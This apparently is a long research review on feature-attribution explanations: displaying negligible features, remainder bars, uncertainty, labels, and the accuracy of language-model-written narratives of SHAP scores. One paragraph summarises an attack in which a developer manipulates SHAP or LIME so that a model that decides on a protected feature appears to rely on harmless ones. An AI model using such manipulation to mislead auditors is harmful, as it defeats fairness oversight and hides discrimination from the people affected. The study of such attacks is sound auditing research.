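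A longer list doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. The owner would see eleven entries of −0.19, but not that dirt accounts for −2.10 in total. Treating the eleven words as a single feature would show the total, and Covert and colleagues suggest grouping correlated features as one way to simplify an explanation. But someone has to decide which features belong together, which is easy for words about dirt but harder for 500 columns of financial data.

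A tool can always show the score of a forbidden feature such as gender or race, whatever its rank. But a low score doesn't prove that the model is fair, because the model can discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode. A dishonest developer can also manipulate the scores. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an attack on models that decide using only a protected feature. The attack makes SHAP or LIME rank harmless features first, although the model still relies on the protected one. An auditor who suspects deception needs access to the model more than a longer list of features. In a small follow-up by Lakkaraju and Bastani, six law students could explore different explanations of the bail classifier, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that auditors should choose their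 own questions.

Covert and colleagues describe the length of an explanation as a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. A more complete explanation can help people picture how a model works, but it can also overload them or give them a false sense of understanding. They cite one study in which people understood SHAP charts less well than simpler explanations, and another in which longer explanations took more effort and sometimes kept people from drawing the right conclusions. They conclude that an incomplete explanation may be more useful if the reader understands it, and that designers should match the detail to the reader's expertise.

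This trade-off is real when the extra entries contain new information, as the scanner's −0.03 does. It is weaker when scores are redundant or very small, because grouping features or reporting the remainder can make the list both shorter and more complete. Most objections to short lists concern choosing what to show by individual size alone.

### Who needs the full list

Developers and auditors need the full list of features, with a margin of error for each score, because they are looking for features that shouldn't be there. They also need explanations of many cases, since a feature ranked near the bottom for one person can be at the top for another. Researchers who want to know how a model works need the low-ranked features too. It is better to remove these in groups, because removing them one at a time can make a working part of the model look useless.

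Someone deciding whether to accept a single output usually needs to know only which features contributed most and how much the rest contributed together. The hotel's owner can ignore the six lowest-ranked words because even their combined contribution is negligible. The reader of the 2,010-token prompt needs to know about the remainder of +4.0, because without it the output would fall from +2.0 to −2.0 and the answer would change.

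People affected by a decision also need a short list, but for a different purpose. An applicant who wants a loan next time needs to know every reason that would be enough for another refusal, even if the credit is split among those reasons and each has a low score. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the model used gender at all, which a list of the main features can't show.

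## How can a display separate main drivers from negligible features?

In a ten-word list for the hotel review, "were" gets its own row and bar, just as "filthy" does. Once a developer has decided where to cut the list, several changes to the display could stop readers from treating the two words alike. Researchers have tested five of them on people: bars instead of coloured text, corrected colours, displays of uncertainty, examples that change only irrelevant features, and a chatbot that points out what an explanation can't show. Remainder bars, neutral bands, rounding, adjustable thresholds and clearer labels are so far supported only by argument. Researchers didn't report separate results for the low end of a ranked list in any of the trials, so applying the findings to low-ranked features is an extrapolation.

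### Bars or coloured text

In the last of their word-rating experiments, Schuff and colleagues compared plain red colouring, corrected colouring and bars. Each of the 60 participants rated words in 50 sentences with each display. The bars were separate from the text, gave every word the same space, and used a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

The bars removed the effect of word length, since a bar takes up the same space however long the word is. They also lowered ratings overall by 0.60 units on the study's hidden scale (standard error 0.16), or about 0.3 of a rating point.

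Ratings rose with the score in much the same way for bars and for plain colour, so bars did little to separate weak words from strong ones. Removing the effect of word length would make the ratings fairer, but it may raise those of low-ranked words relative to the others, because low-ranked words are often short and coloured text made short words seem less important.

Schuff and colleagues expected the fixed scale to stop people from judging each word against its neighbours, but the effect of rank remained. This does little harm for low-ranked features, because the effect makes people discount them.

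Bars might also reduce the confusion between very pale colour and no colour, though the experiment didn't measure this. If the bar for "filthy" is 10 cm long, the bar for "room" is 3.8 mm and the bar for "were" is 0.5 mm, so both are clearly short but still visible.

Schuff and colleagues corrected the colours using the statistical model they had fitted to their first experiment. The model predicted which words people would overrate or underrate, and an algorithm then made the red paler or deeper, step by step, to compensate. In three example sentences, the algorithm removed between 84% and 100% of the predicted distortion.

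The correction helped real readers less. It kept their ratings steady, whereas with plain colours the ratings had drifted during the experiment. But it replaced the effect of word length with a different, equally distorting one, and raised ratings overall by 1.11 units, or about half a rating point. Words with pale colours were rated higher than with plain colouring, which is a problem if the display is meant to make negligible features look negligible.

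One likely reason is that the algorithm deepens the colour of short words, because people tend to underrate them. In the hotel review, that would make "the" and "was" redder than they would be from their scores alone. A developer could fit a new correction that never deepens the colour of words scoring below some threshold, but the colours would still not match the scores.

### One bar for everything else

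A remainder bar shows the combined score of the low-ranked features in place of their individual bars. SHAP's waterfall chart for an income example has ten rows for twelve features, so nine features get their own bars and the last bar combines the other three. The *sv_waterfall* function in the R package shapviz also combines extra features into one bar.

With the default limit of ten rows, the ten-word hotel review has no remainder. The remainder takes up a row, so a developer who wants four words and a remainder has to set the limit to five. The waterfall chart in shapiq, whose code is adapted from SHAP's, then shows "filthy", "cold", "friendly", "but" and a bar labelled "6 other features". That bar shows the reader that some words were left out and what their contributions add up to.

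The bar can still mislead, because positive and negative scores cancel out in the sum it shows. Since the tool sorts features by size, none of the six hidden scores can be larger in size than the 0.25 of "but". A remainder of −0.05 could still consist of three scores of −0.25 and three that add up to +0.70. Removing only the three negative words would then raise the probability of "positive" from 9.5% to 18.2%. The actual hidden scores are much smaller. The positive ones add up to +0.09 and the negative ones to −0.14. Printing these two totals next to the −0.05 would take very little space and show that no large scores are cancelling out.

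A reader could take the label "6 other features" for the name of a category, or think that each of the six features scored −0.05. shapiq uses a better label in its bar chart, "Sum of 6 other features".

The remainder's position and colour can also confuse readers. The waterfall code always puts the remainder at the bottom, where readers expect the least important item. In the earlier example of a 2,010-token prompt, the bottom bar would be +4.0, twenty times as long as any bar above it. The code also draws the remainder in the same red or blue as a single feature. A grey bar, separated from the others by a line, would make it clearer that the remainder isn't the last item in the ranking.

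A remainder is also less informative for LIME than for SHAP. With SHAP, it is the part of the model's output that the displayed features leave unexplained. LIME's scores add up to the output of its own linear model, which may differ from the output of the model being explained, so a LIME chart would need a second number to show that difference.

SHAP's *bar plot* can also group features that carry the same information. To find them, SHAP trains small models on pairs of features and gives each pair a distance from 0 (fully redundant) to 1 (independent). By default, the chart marks groups with a distance below 0.5. In the income data, only relationship and marital status are that close. Grouping can move a low-ranked feature up next to a high-ranked partner, which would help with the eleven words about dirt that each scored too low to make the list. But the bars are then no longer ordered by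 size alone, and a reader who doesn't know this could misjudge the feature that moved.

### A neutral band

The waterfall code in shapiq draws every positive score in the same red and every negative score in the same blue, so "was" (−0.04) is as blue as "filthy" (−2.10). A neutral band would show scores too small to matter in grey, whatever their sign.

For the hotel's owner, the band would run from −0.21 to +0.26, the limits used earlier for a two-point change. The six lowest-ranked words would all be grey. A reader would have less reason to wonder why "staff" helped and "room" hurt, because the chart would no longer emphasise the difference. "Room" and "were" would also look the same, instead of one being pale and the other blank. No one seems to have tested a neutral band.

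A band also creates a sharp cutoff. A word at −0.22 would be blue and a word at −0.20 grey, although their effects are almost equal. The cutoff also depends on the model's output. If the model gave another review a 50% probability, a score of about 0.08 would change it by two percentage points, so "room" could be grey in one explanation and blue in the next with the same score. Readers who compare reviews need to know this, and a developer could state the limit in percentage points beside the chart.

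Grey should also be easy to tell apart from blank. The display should use grey for words with negligible scores and leave blank only what the tool never scored, such as a skipped comma.

### Error bars and rounding

Error bars show how far a score could be from its true value. They can keep a reader from explaining the sign of a score that could be either positive or negative.

But a feature whose error bar crosses zero can still be a main driver if the bar is long. Drawing the neutral band behind the error bars would distinguish such features from negligible ones. With the standard error of 0.06 used earlier, the bar for "room" would lie entirely inside the band, while the bar for "but" would cross its edge.

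The remainder also needs an error bar, which can be long. If the output and the baseline are known exactly, a tool can find the remainder by subtracting the baseline and the four displayed scores from the output. The errors of those four scores combine to 0.06 × √4, or 0.12, and doubling this gives a remainder of −0.05 ± 0.24. That range, from −0.29 to +0.19, extends beyond the neutral band, so these estimates can't show that the six words are negligible together, even though each is negligible on its own. Running the model once without the six words is easier and gives a probability of 10.0%.

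In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested two ways of handling scores that are uncertain because of the inputs, such as readings from an unreliable sensor, rather than because of sampling noise. The first was to show the uncertainty. The researchers varied each uncertain input at random, recalculated its score each time, and added the results to the bar as a violin plot, which is widest at the most likely values. The second was to suppress the uncertainty by penalizing uncertain features when calculating the explanation, so that more of the credit goes to reliable ones. A third version combined the two.

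Showing the uncertainty helped people understand the system, but they took longer and their decisions did not improve. People with a higher tolerance for uncertainty made decisions closer to the system's when they saw the uncertainty. Suppression increased trust, confidence and the quality of decisions. In interviews, participants disagreed about how useful the different versions were.

Suppression is nevertheless a poor way to separate main drivers from negligible features. In one of the study's examples, about the quality of a wine, it changed the scores like this:

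| Feature | Original score | Original rank | Score after suppression | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (uncertain) | +2.5 | 1 | +1.3 | 2 |
| Vinegar taint (uncertain) | −1.2 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 |
| SO2 | +0.9 | 3 | +1.4 | 1 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | 4 | +0.7 | 3 |
| pH | −0.4 | 5 | −0.3 | 5 |

Vinegar taint drops from second to fourth in the ranking because its measurement is unreliable. Wang and colleagues offer two ways to produce such a drop. One retrains the model to rely less on uncertain inputs, so the lower score correctly reflects a smaller influence. The other changes only the explanation, so the lower score is misleading because the model still uses vinegar taint as much as before. Their design shows users that scores have been suppressed and lets them switch back to the original ones, but users who don't switch could easily mistake a main driver for a minor one.

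Rounding is a simpler way to avoid false precision. The experiments on "1 year" and "52 weeks" suggest that people tend to read a more precise figure as more certain. A tool could therefore print only the digits the calculation supports. With a standard error of 0.06, for example, the second decimal place means little.

Rounding to one decimal place would turn the −0.08 for "room" into −0.1, making it look slightly larger. The +0.05 for "staff" would become either +0.1 or 0.0, depending on the rounding rule. Rounding can also produce a zero with a sign. The waterfall code in shapiq rounds to two decimals and adds a plus or minus, so a score of +0.004 appears as a zero with a plus sign on a red bar. Readers could wonder what a positive zero means. Printing "less than 0.1" without a sign would avoid both problems. This wouldn't require a new tool, because shapviz lets developers supply their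 own formatting.

### Letting readers set the threshold

A developer can't know which effects matter to each reader. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 people without technical training in AI and gave them cards showing twelve kinds of explanation. Participants chose and ranked the cards for tasks such as estimating a house price, checking a diabetes risk or preparing for an exam on recognising birds. All participants readily understood the cards that showed feature attribution.

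A few participants suggested ways to shorten the list. One was to show only the ranking and give the scores on demand. Another was to let users set a threshold and hide every feature below it, which a participant thought would "reduce the cognitive load". The participants never used an interface that worked in either way.

Most people wouldn't understand a threshold in log-odds, but the hotel's owner could easily choose one in percentage points. At half a point, the list would contain five words, including "room". At two points it would contain four, and at three the word "but" would also disappear. Watching words disappear as the threshold rises might teach the owner more about the size of their effects than any single chart.

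Many readers won't use this option, given how quickly people often moved on in the study of university dropouts, so the developer's default setting will determine what most people see. A reader who does use the control can raise the threshold until an unwelcome feature disappears, and an auditor should not be able to hide race or gender this way.

Hiding features may also reinforce a mistake that Jin and colleagues observed. Some participants assumed they should act on the features with the highest scores. One saw that body weight mattered more than exercise to the predicted diabetes risk, and planned to change what they ate instead of going to the gym. The scores don't show how changing either one would affect that risk. If a threshold hid exercise, the reader might not consider it.

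### Labels for small scores

A tool could also describe a small score in words, such as "no measurable effect" or "not used". A feature can score zero even though the model uses it, so a developer can justify "not used" only by inspecting the model itself, for instance by finding that the software never passes that feature to the model.

"No measurable effect" could mean either that any effect is tiny or that the calculation was too rough to detect a large one. It also doesn't fit "room", whose effect is measurable with enough samples but too small to matter.

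Labels that mention the evidence would be clearer:

| Label | When it is justified |
|---|---|
| "The model does not use this" | The developer has confirmed it from the model itself |
| "Changes the result by less than 2 points" | The whole margin of error lies within the reader's limit |
| "Too uncertain to say" | The margin of error crosses the limit |
| "Not scored" | The tool left the feature out of the calculation |

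No trial seems to have compared such labels. Some participants in the quiz on disease risk did not conclude from a chart that insulin made no difference, so an explicit label would probably help. However, a label for one feature does not describe the combined effect of several. In the earlier example of redundant cues, the second label would be true of each of the twenty cues, even though removing all of them would reverse the output.

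### Showing that a feature is irrelevant

Instead of telling readers that a feature doesn't matter, an explanation can change it and show that the output stays the same. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, proposed this as a counterpart to counterfactual explanations, which make the smallest change that would produce a different output. An alterfactual explanation makes the largest change that leaves the output alone. If x is the original input, M the model, d a measure of distance and B the boundary between two labels, it is the altered input a that solves

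$$\max_a\ d(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(a)=M(x)\ \text{ and }\ d(a,B)=d(x,B)$$

The second condition requires the altered input to keep its label and stay exactly as far from the boundary as before, so the change can't bring it closer to a different label.

To test the idea, the researchers invented an AI system that judged whether historical documents were forged. It labelled a document forged if the text had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and the parchment was light or medium in colour. The year of creation did not affect the label. The table shows one document with both kinds of explanation.

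| | Original | Alterfactual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 40 | 40 | 51 |
| Parchment | Dark | Light | Dark |
| Year | 150 BC | 200 AD | 150 BC |
| Label | Forged | Forged | Authentic |

The 113 participants, recruited online, saw alterfactual explanations, counterfactual explanations, both or neither. They predicted the system's decision for eight documents and then rated how relevant each feature was. Alterfactual explanations did not significantly improve the predictions, but they improved the relevance ratings by 0.89 standard deviations over counterfactual explanations and 0.82 over no explanation. People who saw both kinds did worse than those who saw only alterfactuals, and Mertes and colleagues suspect that both together were too much to take in.

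The improvement came from the parchment colour, which mattered for only some documents. The groups did not differ significantly on the year, which never mattered. So alterfactual explanations seem to have helped people notice that a feature matters only sometimes. This makes sense, because an alterfactual can change dark parchment to light in a 40-word document but not in a 100-word one. The study doesn't show that these explanations help people recognise an unused feature.

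The comparison is also weak because the researchers moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so the groups were no longer fully random. The statistics for a later question about satisfaction imply that only 45 people remained in the three groups with explanations.

In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) then tried the method on a real neural network that distinguished pictures of ankle boots from sneakers with 96.7% accuracy. They trained an image generator to change each picture as much as possible without changing the label, and 96.2% of its pictures kept the label. The generator changed features such as the colour of a shoe or the width of a boot's shaft.

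This time the results were reversed. Among 131 students and other young adults recruited at a university, those who saw alterfactual explanations predicted the network's decisions better than those who saw counterfactual ones (by 0.51 standard deviations) or none (by 0.79). Adding counterfactuals to the alterfactuals didn't hurt. But no explanation significantly improved people's ratings of which features were relevant. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, since even those without explanations did well on the relevant features. The correct answers were also less certain than in the first study, because the researchers inferred them partly from LIME and SHAP.

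Neither trial shows that people get better at spotting features that never matter. The method also has a technical gap, because changes to two relevant features can cancel out and leave the distance to the boundary unchanged. It doesn't quite fit negligible features either, because they can still have small effects. Every word in the hotel model has some effect, so changing only "room" would shift the prediction slightly and break the second condition. A looser version could allow any change of less than two percentage points. It could then show the owner that the review is still negative, at 10.0%, without its six lowest-ranked words.

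### Correcting readers in conversation

These options change what readers see, but readers can still invent reasons for it. *Explanation Navigator* studied how people come to invent such reasons and whether a chatbot can correct them. Nine people without training in machine learning examined three explanations of why an applicant for a higher credit card limit had received a score of 31: a SHAP chart of six features, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied. For each explanation, the researchers asked which features mattered most, whether a given feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that feature increased, and how the applicant could reach a score of 50.

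No single explanation could answer all four questions, but participants rarely said so. They filled the gaps with plausible assumptions about how the explanations worked. All nine assumed that the steepness or shape of a curve showed how much the feature had mattered. Seven assumed that the counterfactual explanation contained the most important features. The paper calls such explanations "leaky" because readers need to know details that the explanations hide to understand the limits of what they mean.

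More information did not reliably help. When participants saw all three explanations side by side, they often settled on a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant dismissed the SHAP chart because they couldn't make sense of its increases and decreases, and kept using the curves to judge importance. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't correct the misunderstandings either, because its answers never identified the error in the original inference.

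The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the user's question can be answered from the explanation on the screen. If it can't, the chatbot says why and provides an explanation that does allow an answer. They tested it online with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP charts and half curves. Some saw only the explanation and a brief note, others used a reduced chatbot that described the explanation's limits, and the rest used the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. The correct answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

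| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot describes limits | Chatbot also adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised, and the extra explanation added significantly to the benefit of describing the limits. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, so people hadn't simply learned to say "cannot tell" every time.

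Still, the test favoured people with the chatbot, because the chatbot's knowledge base included the misreadings the researchers had found in the interviews, and the quiz asked about the same kinds of inference. People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study than those without one. The quiz came straight afterwards, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Even with the full chatbot, people missed about a third of the unanswerable questions about SHAP charts.

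The study didn't cover low-ranked features, but the method could plausibly be adapted to them. If the hotel's owner asks why the model dislikes rooms, the chatbot could answer that the score gives only the size and direction of one word's effect in this review, that the effect is 0.7 percentage points, and that nothing in the chart explains it. It could then run the model on the same review without "room". This works only if the owner asks, and someone who is satisfied with an invented reason may never ask.

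### The hotel review in five bars

The redrawn explanation below combines the options that cost the reader least. Each block stands for 0.05 in log-odds.

| Word | Score | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| filthy | −2.10 | ██████████████████████████████████████████ |
| cold | −0.80 | ████████████████ |
| friendly | +0.65 | █████████████ |
| but | −0.25 | █████ |
| *Sum of 6 other words* | −0.05 | █ |

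*The other six words made almost no difference. Without them, the model would give this review a 10.0% chance of being positive instead of 9.5%.*

The display could show the list of six words, with their scores and margins of error, only on request. The owner would no longer see "room" presented as the fifth reason, but could still check it. A second line might add that no combination of the six words could move the probability outside the range from 8.8% to 10.8%, which rules out large scores that cancel each other out.

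The sentence about the other six words must be based on running the model for each review, rather than on a template reused for every small remainder. Suppose the four main words had left another review at +0.03, a 50.7% chance of being positive. The same remainder of −0.05 would lower that chance to 49.5%. The bar would be just as short, but the correct sentence would be that the other six words changed the label from positive to negative.

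## Do explanations written by language models repeat the error?

Developers increasingly use language models to turn a table of attribution scores into a short written explanation, or narrative. A bar chart of the scores for the hotel review shows at a glance that "filthy" mattered far more than "room", but a narrative may give both words a sentence of the same length.

### From scores to sentences

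In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues had GPT-4 write narratives from SHAP scores. They gave it a description of the data, an explanation of how SHAP works, and the value and score of every feature. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about only the most important features.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, left the weaker features out of the prompt. They included a table of four features, with the name, description, score, value and average value of each. They told the model to make each feature's rank and sign clear, and to suggest briefly why the feature could have contributed in this way.

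Suppose a language model receives the top five words of the hotel review and describes them in order. It might begin with "The word 'filthy' counted against the review, since guests care about cleanliness" and end with "The mention of the room also counted against it, since guests who bring up their room usually have a complaint."

The two sentences have the same structure, although the scores are −2.10 and −0.08. "Also counted against it" gives the right sign but doesn't indicate the size. The second half of each sentence adds a reason that isn't in the scores. A chart reader would have to invent that reason, but here the tool supplies it. Readers who expect people to mention only what matters have little cause to doubt it.

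### Rank, sign and value

To check narratives automatically, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had GPT-4o read each one and extract the rank, sign and value it gave for every feature. Software then compared these with the original table. The method flagged all 60 narratives that GPT-4o had written from shuffled scores, and one of 53 correct narratives written by people.

They used it on narratives about football awards, credit risk and students' exam results. The 2024 figures are ranges over four runs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models on 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission.

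| Study | Model writing the narrative | Rank correct | Sign correct | Value correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues | GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% |
| | Mistral Large 2407 | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
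| | Mistral Large 2512 | 80.5% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| | Ministral 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 71.2% | 95.5% |

The two tests used different cases, so the table doesn't show whether models improved between them. In the 2026 test, the two most expensive models were the most accurate, and stronger models are now available.

Most of the sign errors make the explanation sound more plausible. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs in the table before giving it to the models, so that scoring goals might appear to hurt a team's chances of an award. The models changed 15–31% of the signs back. Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same tendency with genuine scores. In 86% of sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour,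 but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) gives an extreme example from a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the one credit narrative the paper describes in detail, the model presented three factors as raising the applicant's risk when their scores indicated that they lowered it.

Neither study reports errors for low-ranked features, because the models received scores for only the top three or four features. The sentence about "room" would pass all three checks anyway, because "room" does rank fifth, has a negative score, and appears in the review. None of the checks compares the wording with the size of the score.

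Revising a narrative until it passes a check can make the over-interpretation worse. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had one copy of a model write narratives and another report errors in rank, sign or value. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 3 out of 100. But the checking models had trouble with words such as "slightly" and "minor", which don't show which of two weak features ranks higher. In a revised football narrative that the checker could read more easily, a "minor boost" had become a "modest boost as the third most important feature". The new wording makes the rank clearer, but a reader would learn more from "minor" about whether the feature mattered.

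### Reasons that sound right

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also extracted the reasons that the models had added. These can't be checked against the scores, so they tried to measure how plausible each one was by its perplexity, which shows how unexpected a sentence is to a language model. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity of a sentence of N tokens is

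$$\text{PPL}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

If every token has a probability of ¼, the perplexity is 4. For Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". Rewriting 47 of the extracted reasons to make them less sensible raised the perplexity of all but five.

Perplexity was much less useful on the narratives with reversed signs. The reasons in these narratives should have been stranger and so raised perplexity, but average perplexity fell for two of the four models. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models had generated the most plausible wording possible. If so, the models can produce a reasonable-sounding explanation whichever sign a feature is given.

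Even a perfect measure of plausibility would not solve the problem with "room". The claim that guests who mention their room usually have a complaint is equally plausible whether the word scored −2.10, −0.08 or 0. Filtering out implausible reasons would leave the ones readers are most likely to believe.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a different way to check narratives. ELIA is a web application that explains the behaviour of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. One of its pages shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives an image of the heatmap and a list of the strongest influences, and describes them in prose. Qwen then splits its description into separate claims. Software checks numerical claims against the data, and Qwen judges whether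 the more general claims are plausible.

Across three attribution methods, 181 of 204 claims about the heatmaps (89%) passed ELIA's check, but a published example shows that a claim can pass with an invented reason. It said that the token "The" had an average score of 0.16 and played a significant part because it "set the formal tone and introduced the subject matter". ELIA marked the claim as verified because 0.16 was above its threshold of 0.08 for a significant token. The score supports the token's significance but not the reason given for it. "The" was one of the stronger tokens here, so this isn't an error about a weak feature. A high enough threshold would at least catch a claim that "room" was significant.

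### Weak and unused features in the text

A language model can mention a feature in its narrative even when it wasn't given that feature's score. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave the models scores for only three features, but also included the rest of the person's profile and typical values for people who had received a favourable decision. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned just over one of the other 14 features in each loan narrative, and Mistral Large 2512 mentioned nearly three of the other 22 in each narrative about a student.

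The models had no information about whether these features mattered. They seem to have included them partly because they were favorable. Law school narratives mentioned the undergraduate grade average in 45% of cases when it was above that of accepted applicants, and in 25% when it was below. The researchers checked whether the narratives gave the right values for these extra features, but not whether they exaggerated the features' influence.

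In the same study, the prompts included each student's health and stated that the prediction model had not used it. GPT-4o mini mentioned health anyway for 12 of the 43 students whose health was fair or worse, but for only one of the other 57. In nearly half of these mentions, GPT-4o mini wrote that health affected the outcome. That is only about six narratives from a weak model, but it is a clear case of a language model giving an unused feature a role because it seemed relevant.

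In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) measured how often a language model's explanations cite irrelevant variables. They trained a model with about 2 billion active parameters to estimate how much a student would benefit from a course and to explain the estimate. In a simulation, only three of 21 variables changed the benefit. The model never cited an irrelevant variable when its training examples came from the true effects, but 26% of the variables it cited were irrelevant when the examples came from a realistic statistical estimate. That share varied greatly over five repetitions.

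Across both conditions, 99.8% of the narratives passed an audit of their numbers. The estimate was noisy, and the language model described the noise accurately. The narratives were faithful in that sense, since the statistical model may have used the irrelevant variables. But a teacher who read one would still be misled about which students benefit.

None of these studies measures invented reasons for weak features separately from invented reasons for strong ones. Researchers could do this by giving a writing model the same review several times, with the score for "room" set to −0.80, −0.08 and 0, and recording how often the model mentions the word, how strongly it describes the effect, and whether it adds a reason. If the model gave the reason just as often at 0 as at −0.80, the reason could not have come from the score.

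### Convincing or correct

The main argument for narratives is that people without technical training understand them. In surveys by Martens and colleagues, over 90% of a general audience found GPT-4's narratives convincing, and 83% of data scientists said they would probably use them to explain predictions to such an audience. People also answered more questions about credit decisions correctly with a narrative than with a SHAP chart. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinical explanations, reports that the system's narratives were rated 0.79 for how well they helped people make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for SHAP scores alone.

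These results provide little evidence about whether narratives prevent over-interpretation. A false reason can be convincing. Also, one of the three scored questions in the credit survey was about what would happen if two features rose or fell, which SHAP scores don't show. A narrative may have helped respondents answer that question by suggesting a direction that the scores didn't support.

ELIA's user study has a different weakness. Eighteen computer science students answered questions about its pages, and even the novices got 95% right. But nobody used the pages without the prose, so the students might have done as well with the charts alone. They also often relied on the person running the session for context, and rated the heatmap page lower than the other two.

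Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a plausible rationale is no evidence of what caused a decision. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Before crediting a model with an explanation, researchers should rule out that it generated a reason to fit an outcome it already had. The paper is about language models that explain human choices, so it applies to attribution scores only by analogy.

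For the hotel review, this would mean giving a model the text and the label "negative" without any scores. If it still wrote that guests who mention their room usually have a complaint, the scores would have added nothing to that reason. The experiment with reversed signs also suggests that models can produce such reasons regardless of the scores, since they found plausible reasons for many of the reversed ones.

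Wang's argument is a good reason to distrust the second half of the sentence about "room", but not to reject prose explanations altogether. A narrative can state that "room" changed the probability by less than one percentage point, which is clearer than a short bar on a chart. It can also state that a feature played no part. In explanations for some law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that their race and gender had played no role in the decision, which was correct in the sense that neither was an input to the prediction model.

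Such disclaimers take up space, however. Under a 250-word limit, narratives with this disclaimer mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for narratives without it. Non-white applicants received the disclaimer about three times as often as white applicants, and therefore received less information about the rest of their application. It makes more sense to cover all negligible features in one sentence than to deny the influence of each one separately.

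### Rules for the prompt and the check

The simplest precaution is to give the language model only the features above the cut-off. The prompt should leave out the other features' values as well as their scores, because models pick up features from a profile too. Using fewer features also reduces mistakes. He and Martens found that accuracy was noticeably lower with eight features than with four.

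The prompt should set a maximum number of features but no minimum. Pratama and Tseng required at least three named features and banned numerals. In a case with one main driver, the first rule would force the model to mention two minor features, and the second would stop it from giving the size of their effects.

Pan and colleagues applied cut-offs before any writing began. They excluded variables whose average contribution was less than a fifth of the strongest variable's, then cited the largest contributions for each student until these covered 90% of the total, up to a limit of five. To prevent invented mechanisms, they allowed only explanatory phrases that software had derived from the fitted model, for example that lower mathematics achievement goes with larger benefits. On real student data, 98.8% of narratives passed the audit, and the remaining errors included giving the wrong direction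 for small contributions.

When an explanation cites only some features, its text must also state the combined contribution of the rest. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the baseline and the five cited contributions add up to 0.195, but the estimate is 0.215. The missing 0.020 appears in the table behind the narrative, but the text leaves it out, even though it is larger than the last contribution the text describes.

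A model can also produce false reasons when it isn't given the baseline or the total of the scores not displayed. For a third of the students in the test by Van den Bulck and colleagues, all three displayed features counted in the student's favour, yet the decision was unfavourable. In these cases, two of the models presented favourable features as risks. The researchers' description of the prompt mentions neither the baseline nor the total, which could have shown why three favourable features weren't enough.

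After the text is finished, a different model should extract its claims, and software should compare them with the scores, checking both the sign and the size of each effect. The check should also flag any feature that wasn't in the prompt and any reason that isn't from an approved list. Nobody should polish the text afterward. In another version of He and Martens's system, a second agent gave the writer instructions for fixing each error. When another agent also suggested edits for flow, 28 of the 100 narratives still had errors at the end, compared with 9 without those suggestions, partly because the agent suggested regrouping features or reversing an effect to fit common sense.

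A narrative of the hotel review that follows these rules could read:

*The model gives this review a 9.5% chance of being positive. "Filthy" made by far the largest difference: without it, the chance would be 46%. Without "cold", it would be 19%. "Friendly" counted in the review's favour, and without it the chance would be 5%. "But" lowered the chance slightly, from 12%. The other six words together made a difference of half a percentage point.*

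Software can check every figure in this text by rerunning the model, and the text contains no reasons that would need a different kind of evidence.
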